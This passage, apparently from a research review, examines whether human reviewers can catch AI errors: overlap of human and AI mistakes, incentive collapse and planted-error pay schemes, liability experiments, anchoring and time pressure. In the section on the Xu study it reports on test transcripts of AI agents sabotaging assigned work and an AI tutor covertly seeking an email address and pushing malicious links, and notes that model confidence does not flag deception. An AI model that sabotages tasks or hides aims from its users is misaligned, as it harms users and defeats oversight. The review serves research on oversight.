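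One set of experiments in the review used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. On photographs of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That may be true, but part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. When the AI is more accurate, the cases where only the AI is right must outnumber those where only the person is right, so someone who overrides the AI without any insight will lose more correct answers than they gain. The reverse holds when the person is more accurate. On the bird photographs, only the person must have been right in at least 8 per cent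 of cases. On the hotel reviews, the scores are compatible with there being no such cases.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their 2024 review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) and again found a loss. They had AI agents search the literature and extract the results, and checked samples of the agents' work. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers). There had been some reason to think the loss might be disappearing, because the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems.

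Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so the rest can show that AI helps people but not whether the people added anything to the AI. The pooled figure also averages over large differences between experiments. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test because those experiments may differ in other ways too.

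### A direct measurement of the share

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues measured how far human and AI errors overlap in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual lookups, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. To measure how people did without AI help, they had 420 lay people from an online panel answer about 18 questions each, and took the majority answer from three people per question. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. It scored 98.3 per cent on one source of 300 factual questions, which left people almost nothing to correct, so the researchers excluded that source from the comparison. They used part of the rest to tune their methods and tested on the remaining 952 questions.

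The model was right on 68.9 per cent of these questions and the human majority on 49.9 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent. If errors had been independent within each source, that share would have been about 12 per cent, so people tended to get the same questions wrong as the model.

Always choosing the better of the human and AI answers would have raised the score to almost 78 per cent. Xu and colleagues tried routing, using the human answer where confidence ratings favoured it, and reached 69.3 per cent. That gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. The researchers estimated that their study had a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, barely above the 5 per cent rate at which such a test gives false alarms. An earlier Google DeepMind study of fact-checking found a larger gain, where people were only seven points behind the AI.

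The model's stated confidence gave some indication of whether its answers were right. Across the whole benchmark, it was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 81 per cent of the time. But low confidence identifies questions that the model may get wrong, and people may not be able to answer those questions either. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7 per cent and the human majority scored 35.2 per cent.

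On the three sets of deception transcripts, the figure fell from 81 per cent to about 50 per cent, the same as random confidence scores would produce. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong. Sending people only the cases where the model's confidence is low would then miss errors at the same rate as choosing cases at random.

Xu and colleagues consider deception detection especially promising for complementarity, partly because people and the model disagreed on 60 per cent of the transcripts in SHADE-Arena, a set in which an AI agent may be sabotaging its assigned work. This disagreement is weak evidence, because two parties who were both guessing would also disagree often, and each would sometimes be right where the other was wrong. The model scored 58 per cent and the people 42 per cent, while answering "suspicious" every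 time would have scored about 67 per cent, since about two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive.

The results were more encouraging on transcripts of an AI tutor with a hidden aim, where people scored 83 per cent and the model 82 per cent but they made different kinds of errors. People caught the tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model caught suspicious links that the tutor presented as educational material. If that pattern held on fresh transcripts, a reviewer would have reason to override the model in some cases but not others.

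The researchers also showed 46 new participants the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 per cent. Most of the improvement came from questions that the model had got right:

| | Unaided | With the model's top two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
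| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpreted this as overreliance. But accuracy on the questions the model got wrong did not fall, and unaided people had answered fewer than one in five of those questions correctly, so most participants had no better answer to give.

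In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items. They found considerable room for people and AI to do better together than either did alone. But people with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often than people without it, even when their overall accuracy rose. The methods the researchers tried for combining human and AI answers improved little, on average, on the better of the two.

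How the work is divided can also keep the person from contributing what they could have. In another condition, Xu and colleagues had the model split each question into subtasks and ask people about the ones it was unsure of. This method got all 17 low-confidence deception questions wrong. In one transcript, a tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the case into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

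The 8.9 per cent figure applies only to these people, this model and these questions. Many of the questions call for a specialist, but no participant took part as a specialist. The instructions let participants use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so the "person alone" answers were not always unaided. The questions came largely from public datasets, and the model may have seen some of them in training.

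### Estimating the share with experts

Results from lay people are a poor guide to what a radiologist or a tax lawyer could add, so an organisation has to measure the share with the people who will do the reviewing. The evaluator draws a random sample of real cases and has these experts answer them without the AI's advice, but with the files, tools and time they would have at work. The experts should also have any information the AI never receives, such as a conversation with the patient, because it is a likely source of correct overrides. The evaluator then runs the AI on the same cases, with the version and settings the organisation uses, and sorts the cases into four groups: both right, only the AI right, only the person right, and both wrong.

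The right answers need to come from something other than expert opinion, such as a later biopsy or the outcome of an audit. If a panel of similar experts decides what is right, every case in which the AI detects something that experts usually miss will count as an AI error. This inflates the person's share, especially when the AI is much better than the experts.

The evaluator should also score the experts as they will work, whether alone or in a group. In Xu and colleagues' test, the majority answer of three people scored 49.9 per cent, while individuals averaged 43.5 per cent. If one doctor will review each case, a panel's majority score will probably overstate what that doctor can add.

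Random sampling wastes more expert judgements as the AI improves. An AI with a 1 per cent error rate makes about ten errors in 1,000 cases, so only about ten of 1,000 expert judgements would be on cases it got wrong. Researchers need fewer judgements if they run the AI on a large archive of cases with known outcomes, pick out its errors, and give those to the experts along with enough other cases to hide the reason for the selection. The share of all cases in which the AI is wrong and the experts are right is then the AI's error rate multiplied by the fraction of its errors that the experts get right.

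Suppose the AI makes 200 errors in 20,000 archived cases and the experts answer 60 of those 200 correctly. The share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the experts are right is 1 per cent times 30 per cent, or 0.3 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. Perfect reliance, which means overriding the AI in only those cases, could raise accuracy from 99 to 99.3 per cent. The method is less reliable if the AI trained on the archived cases, because it will make fewer errors on them than on new ones.

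A second expert can help separate knowledge from luck. If the first expert was right on those 60 cases because of something in the file, a second expert with the same file should be right on most of them too. If the first was guessing, the second will do no better on those 60 than on the other 140.

This procedure gives the most that better reliance could achieve. It doesn't give d or f, which depend on how people behave when they can see the advice.

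### Repeating the measurement after an upgrade

A new model changes both the number and the kind of errors, but its accuracy score measures only the number. Suppose an upgrade cuts the AI's errors in the reviewer's 1,000 cases from 50 to 25 without adding new ones, and the reviewer was right on 30 of the original 50. Depending on which errors the upgrade removed, the reviewer could be right on as few as 5 of the remaining 25 or on all of them. If the new model can read the handwritten notes that the old one couldn't, the reviewer loses their most useful cue. The reviewer's own accuracy may also have changed, since, as Bainbridge warned, people who mostly watch a system work can lose the skill they need to correct it.

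As the AI improves, even a more capable reviewer can go from raising accuracy to lowering it. Suppose this reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the AI's errors and overrides 1 per cent of its right answers. With the old model, they fix 20 answers in 1,000 and spoil about ten. After the upgrade, they fix ten and still spoil about ten, so the review no longer improves accuracy. If the next model makes only ten errors in 1,000, they will fix four answers and spoil about ten.

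## Assessing whether careful checking pays for the person

A reviewer who could correct some of a model's errors has to spend time looking for them, and as the model improves, each careful check becomes less likely to find one. Suppose a check takes four minutes, accepting the answer takes one, and the employer pays $1 per case. Each check costs the reviewer $3 in lost pay. If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a careful check always finds the error, the reviewer gives up an average of $60 for each error found. At 1 per cent, the figure is $300. A reviewer who gains less from finding an error than the pay lost in looking for it is better off accepting everything.

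Such a reviewer may be well trained and know that the AI makes mistakes. Accepting a wrong answer can still be overreliance, since the evidence against it may be one click away. But the cause is the terms of the job, which a reminder to be more sceptical doesn't change.

### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Employers usually can't see how hard a reviewer is checking, so they pay for results. When the AI is nearly always right, a careful reviewer and someone who copies the AI get nearly the same results, so the employer has to offer a very large reward for a very small difference. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, a rational employer may respond by delaying the better AI, using it without effective review, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.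 This can happen even when the person and the AI together would produce the best outcome. In an earlier, related model by Susan Athey and colleagues, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, a better AI can harm a firm if it leads people to try less.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e), and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The final answer is right with probability

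1 − p(1 − q(e))

The reviewer knows p and the payment rule, and chooses the level of effort that best balances expected pay against the cost of effort. More effort catches more errors, but each additional unit of effort costs at least as much as the previous one and raises the catch rate by no more than the previous one did. Checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, and pay is never negative.

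Suppose the reviewer cares only about average pay. If pay rises linearly with the number of right answers, keeping effort above a fixed minimum requires expected pay of at least C/p per case, where C depends on that minimum. Yin and colleagues also cover other rules that depend only on which answers were right, such as bonuses for high scores. Under these rules, the required pay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which rises more slowly than 1/p but still has no upper limit. They call this incentive collapse.

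The proof relies on effort changing the result only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. A little more effort therefore raises expected pay in proportion to p, but the effort is just as burdensome when p is small. As p shrinks, the gap in pay between a right and a wrong answer has to grow to keep the effort worthwhile. Because pay can't go below zero, the employer can't create that gap with fines and has to pay it on right answers, and nearly all answers are right. For the more general rules, pay must rise ever more steeply as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, and adding up those increases gives the logarithm.

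### A worked example

The simplest version of the model makes the catch rate equal to the effort, so q(e) = e, and sets its cost at e²/2. A reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors then bears a cost of 0.125 per case. If the employer pays R for each right answer, the reviewer's expected gain is

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

This is highest when e = Rp, with e capped at 1. To keep e at 0.5, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p.

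| AI error rate | Reward per right answer needed to catch half the errors | Share of errors caught if the reward stays at 10 | Final error rate if the reward stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 10 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1% | 0.1% |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the employer has to pay 50 per right answer to get effort that costs the reviewer 0.125.

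In the last column, upgrading the AI from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy makes the final results worse, because the reviewer's checking declines faster than the AI's errors do. Further upgrades improve the results again. Incentive collapse therefore doesn't always lower overall accuracy, and may barely affect it when the model is very strong. It matters most where the person is there to stop rare and dangerous errors, because nobody is now looking for them.

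Effort falls gradually in this example, but it can also stop altogether. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a level of AI proficiency above which the person makes no effort. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can move a worker abruptly from one of these to another, so a manager who expects vigilance to fade slowly may get no warning.

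How carefully people check also depends on what they believe the AI's error rate is, which may differ from the real rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how these mistaken beliefs affect effort. In the worked example, with the reward still at 10, a reviewer who thought a 99 per cent accurate AI was wrong 5 per cent of the time would catch half of its errors instead of a tenth.

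### Ways around the result

An employer could make careful checking worthwhile for reviewers by fining them for wrong answers. If the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, paying 1 for a right answer and charging 49 for a wrong one creates the necessary gap of 50 between the two. A reviewer who catches half the errors then averages about 0.75 per case. Few people would accept a job with fines that large, although the risk of a malpractice suit can have a similar effect.

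The general theorem also requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can instead design a rule for it, such as a bonus of 82 for every batch of 100 cases without a mistake. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer who maximises their expected gain would again catch half the errors. They would earn the bonus for about 61 per cent of batches, which would cost the employer an average of 0.50 per case instead of nearly 50. But if the next model erred in only 0.1 per cent of cases, the reviewer would catch only about 7 per cent of its errors for the same bonus. The employer would then have to use batches of about 1,000 cases and find out the right answer to every case in them.

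Making checks faster or easier helps under any rule. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Cachon advises this, and in the worked example, halving the effort of a check halves the reward needed. Cachon also values people who can judge which tasks the AI handles reliably. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and eight of them fall in 50 cases of a recognisable type. The error rate in those 50 is 16 per cent, so a reward of about 3 per right answer is enough to get half of those errors caught, compared with 50 if the person can't tell which cases are more likely to contain errors.

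### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy. The employer makes the AI give wrong answers in a randomly chosen share ρ of cases where the right answer is known, and pays the reviewer a bonus b for each one corrected. In the simple model, the reviewer expects to earn ρbe in bonuses per case and chooses e = ρb, which does not depend on the AI's own error rate p. With planted errors in 5 per cent of cases and a bonus of 10, the reviewer catches half of all errors, planted or real. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per case.

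Ordinary spot checks don't have this effect. An employer who pays for right answers on a random sample of cases is still mostly paying for cases where the AI was right, and Yin and colleagues include such schemes in their impossibility result. Planted errors work because they make errors common enough to be worth looking for. (They can also measure how many errors people catch, which is a separate use.)

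The remedy fails if reviewers can recognise planted errors before checking, because they will then check only those. Partial recognition weakens the remedy. If a reviewer thinks an ordinary case has a 1 per cent chance of being planted, instead of 5 per cent, their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Real errors from the AI's past work are the hardest to recognise, but a strong model makes few of them. The employer can create as many errors as it wants by altering the AI's answers, provided that they look like the AI's natural mistakes. With numerical answers, a small change may fall within the accepted tolerance and a large one may be obvious. Recognition matters less in work such as proofreading, where finding an error takes careful reading and fixing it is easy.

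A bonus for catching planted errors can also cause underreliance. The model assumes that reviewers never change right answers to wrong ones, but on yes/no questions a reviewer could reverse every answer without reading the case and collect every bonus. That would earn 0.50 per case with no effort, while an honest reviewer earns 0.25 and spends effort worth 0.125. The employer therefore also has to reward right answers on the other cases, or penalise overrides of good advice.

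In this work, nobody has yet shown that real reviewers respond as the theory predicts. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data with simulated workers, whose effort followed an assumed formula. They report budget savings of about 80 and 70 per cent for the same statistical precision. The scheme still beat the alternatives when the simulated workers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the expected effort.

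### An experiment with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people less careful by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. This older working paper was still unpublished in December 2024, when Collins (2024) criticised it in his blog post *Human-AI collaboration*.

The recruiters had to decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell’Acqua built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were for practice and the other 32 counted. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20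 for accuracy.

The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

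Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI clearly spent longer on each résumé than those with the 85 per cent AI, though the number of clicks, a second measure of effort, did not clearly differ. The 75 per cent group also decided correctly slightly more often, but a difference that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.52). Their advantage on the confidence-weighted score was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The experiment is therefore good evidence that the quality of the AI affects how long people spend on each résumé, but weak evidence that it affects how well they decide.

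The paper's title also fits the time data poorly. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent almost as long on a résumé as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent 50 per cent longer. The extra time may not have been worth it to them. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy, each additional right answer was worth about 63 cents, and ten seconds of a recruiter's time was worth about 11 cents at the average hourly rate. Spending ten more seconds would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a right answer by about 18 percentage points. Recruiters with the weaker AI were about one percentage point more accurate than those with the better one.

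Collins objects that the experiment leaves out the most important comparison, which is with the AI working alone. The better AI alone would have been right 85 per cent of the time, more than ten points above the recruiters who used it. They overrode about 26 recommendations in 100, which implies that they corrected roughly 8 errors and changed roughly 18 right answers to wrong ones. Collins concludes that an employer should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also points out that the instructions gave different accuracy figures for the two systems but also described them in different words. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so the wording may have caused part of the effect. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results for time and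 effort.

His main objection is right if the aim is accuracy, but comparing the two AIs still tests whether people look harder when they expect more errors. Dell'Acqua suggests that an employer may get better results from a lower-quality AI, but his theoretical model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Recruiters without AI were right 72 per cent of the time. When the AI is much better than the person, making it worse to keep the person alert loses more accuracy than their attention can restore. Separate work by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that less effort may not reduce accuracy much anyway.

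Recruiters who used the perfect AI made the clearest mistake in the experiment. Dell'Acqua told them that its recommendations were right more than 99 per cent of the time, yet they overrode about 15 per cent of them, and every override was an error. People can therefore underrely on an AI even when checking it has no benefit.

### Time quotas and reputation

Many reviewers earn a fixed salary, so their incentives come from targets, managers and the fear of blame. A quota has the same effect as the pay per case in the opening example, because time spent checking one case is taken from another. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which checking weakened under time pressure and on complex work, where failures are most likely. If an employer raises the quota because the model has improved, the reviewer has less time for each check, and each check is also less likely to find an error.

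Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. A reviewer who never disagrees with the AI gives the employer little reason to keep a reviewer, so some people may override it to show their own judgement. Managers encourage this when they praise overrides without checking whether they were right.

### Liability

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how jurors might judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, each against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality.

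In one of the cases, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when they heard nothing about AI, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73 per cent when the AI had found it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a November 2026 news report, says that in the other case, a missed lung cancer, 79 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer (Bettelheim, 2026).

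Jurors were more lenient toward radiologists when they knew the AI's error rate. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they knew how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. Bettelheim reports that telling jurors the error rate also helped radiologists whom the AI had contradicted.

These results suggest that liability encourages some kinds of checking and discourages others. A radiologist who looks for abnormalities that the AI missed is protected if they find one. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm saves the patient an unnecessary scan but gains little legally, and one who dismisses a true alarm faces a higher risk of losing in court. The legally safe choice is to act on every alarm, so Bernstein worries that doctors will order extra scans and exams. An evaluator should therefore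 measure overrides of alarms and overrides of all-clears separately.

Fear of lawsuits is already common among radiologists. The paper *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52 per cent named it as a source of stress. The paper also reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images, which would let a patient's lawyer see every disagreement between the radiologist and the AI.

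Following the AI does not always protect doctors. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose and whose patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups judged accepting the advice more reasonable than rejecting it. The Americans rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 and rejecting it 4.74. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, the American ratings were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, and the researchers found the two choices equivalent in every group. A doctor who rejected the standard dose had departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice, so the study can't fully separate the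 effects of each. The results do suggest that doctors have no clear legal reason to follow or reject a strong model's advice when it goes beyond current practice.

Appearing to check carefully may also reduce legal risk. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up by Bernstein's group that used the same hypothetical case. Nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors found that a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53 per cent for one who had reviewed it twice, although both reached the same wrong conclusion. A hospital could require a recorded second look, but if that look is hurried, it may reduce the hospital's legal risk without catching many more errors.

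All these results come from people reading invented cases, and Bettelheim notes that few legal precedents exist. The rules may also change, because the American Medical Association wants laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could make doctors less afraid to disagree with an AI, but could also remove one reason to check it.

### Questions to ask about a workplace

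- How many cases does a reviewer have to check carefully to find one AI error, and what do they gain from finding it?
- How long does a proper check take, and how much time does the quota leave for each case?
- If a reviewer accepts a wrong answer, does anyone find out?
- Who gets into more trouble, a reviewer who wrongly overrides the AI or one who wrongly accepts its answer?
- Does the employer reward overrides only when they turn out to be right?
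- Did the employer review pay, quotas and targets after the last model upgrade?
- If the employer plants errors, can reviewers recognise them, and do reviewers lose anything by overriding good advice?

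## Identifying the conditions in which people miss the model's errors

Pay and feedback can make people check more carefully, but they still miss errors they could have caught. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which people solved seven reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot that gave the wrong answer about half the time. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they were right. When they opened the chat, they overrode 42 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for participants who had neither the pay nor the feedback.

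The paid group also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, 92 per cent against 88, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Their d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others. Nobody recorded people's initial judgements, so these rates include puzzles on which they would have agreed with the chatbot anyway. Yet the paid group still accepted 58 per cent of the wrong answers. Some of them may not have made much effort for twenty cents, but others were probably trying to spot the errors and failing.

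The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, each with a short explanation. People could have exposed them with a little arithmetic, so accepting them was overreliance.

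In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed 80 per cent of its wrong answers. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have fallen for the same answer alone. The share of right answers is a better guide:

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers therefore lowered people's scores by about 14 points. They opened the chat on only 53 per cent of those puzzles, so if it had no effect when they left it closed, it lowered their scores by about 27 points when they opened it. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident.

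### Lacking the skill to verify

People who can't work out the right answer or notice that something in the AI's answer doesn't fit have to judge it by how plausible it sounds, and the most plausible errors are the ones they would have made anyway. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test were more likely to reject the chatbot's tempting wrong answers. In a study by von Felten and colleagues, lay people diagnosed colds, influenza and dengue fever, and an AI trained on too many dengue cases reinforced their tendency to ignore how rare a disease is.

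People can miss a model's error even when they have already reached the right answer themselves. In a pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw a made-up AI opinion and then answered again. When the opinion was wrong, the share of right diagnoses fell by 24 points, while the doctors' confidence rose by about six. Many of them had made the right diagnosis alone, but this did not enable them to recognize the AI's error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more as an answer becomes harder to confirm independently.

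AI advice seems to discourage people from saying "I don't know", even when they can't check the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, choosing questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without the chatbot answered "I don't know" 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who could consult it. In another, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it, while the share of right answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

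Financial incentives helped only a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". They asked for advice less often and gave more right answers, but those with the chatbot still said "I don't know" only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with 21 to 41 per cent for those without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who doesn't know the turtle's colour has little reason to reject a chatbot's answer, especially if chatbots have usually been right before. The fall in right answers is better evidence of harm, because people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. In a workplace that asks reviewers to refer cases they can't judge, a sharp drop in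 referrals after the AI is introduced may mean that reviewers have stopped noticing what they don't know.

### Seeing the advice first

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one sees. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

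For numerical estimates, researchers measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

w = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A pathologist who estimated 20 per cent without the AI, saw its estimate of 40 per cent and settled on 30 per cent would have a w of 0.5. In a statistical model of all the estimates, participants gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's.

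Giving advice a weight near one half can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually better than either. It is a mistake when the advice is bad. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI influenced participants less on images where it was further from the truth than their own initial estimates, but it still influenced them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) found that AI assistance did the most harm where the AI was furthest from the truth. When the AI's stated probability of a disease was off by more than 80 points out of 100, the radiologists' own estimates became about 17 points worse. This is roughly what would happen if they gave the AI a fifth of the weight however wrong it was.

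Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice overturned a right judgement. They treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7 per cent, the participant had been on the right side without the AI and moved to the wrong side with it. In another 29, the participant moved from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

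The share of wrong advice that people accepted would be higher than 7 per cent, because the denominator of that figure includes every case in which the AI was right. However, the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. Pathologists' estimates vary from one day to the next, and the participants never did a second round without the AI, which would have shown how many would have crossed the 25 per cent line anyway.

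Advice that comes first can also distort the evidence that might have corrected it. For *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 241 people who said they were doctors and analysed the decisions of the 223 who passed attention checks. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second.

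| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "high sensitivity" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
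| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions made the labels look accurate. They gave the drug to more of the patients with the "high sensitivity" label, so about 65 per cent of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48 per cent of the others. To notice that the labels were inaccurate, a doctor had to compare the two groups using only the patients who took the drug.

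That comparison would not have settled the matter either, because a typical doctor treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, too few to rule out a difference in recovery rates of up to 28 percentage points. A doctor who began with some faith in the labels could reasonably have kept some of it. Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have been sensible to defer, since they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests.

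In the second experiment, the doctors made a much clearer mistake by rating a useless drug as moderately effective. But no group worked without the labels, and people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The labels can explain only the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings. Even that effect may not be specific to AI, since the researchers had found the same pattern in members of the public using labels that weren't presented as coming from an AI.

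The experiments show that giving people outcome data is not enough to correct a model's error, because the model's advice affects which outcomes they see. A hospital that treats only the patients an AI recommends will never find out how the others would have responded to treatment.

### Working under time pressure

Experiments give only weak evidence that time pressure makes people accept more of an AI's errors, even though it leaves them less time to verify answers. Rosbach and colleagues gave their participants a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Participants moved slightly further towards the AI's estimate with the countdown, with an average weight of 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a version of w that always lies between 0 and 1. But they abandoned a right judgement after wrong advice in 19 of 280 cases both with the countdown and without it.

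The reversals under time pressure did look more serious. Final estimates in those cases were 27.8 points from the truth on average, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. But with only 19 cases in each condition, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

In one experiment, time pressure made people worse at solving puzzles but no more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and another 257 unlimited time. People with 30 seconds followed 72 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 75 per cent for those with unlimited time. They followed 67 per cent of its right answers, compared with 80 per cent. Without the chatbot, time pressure cut the share of right answers from 47 to 33 per cent.

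A countdown poorly reproduces the pressure of a busy clinic, which comes from a queue of cases and builds up over a shift. If reviewers at a workplace miss more errors late in the day, the cause may be fatigue or a growing backlog, which neither experiment tested.

### After a long run of correct advice

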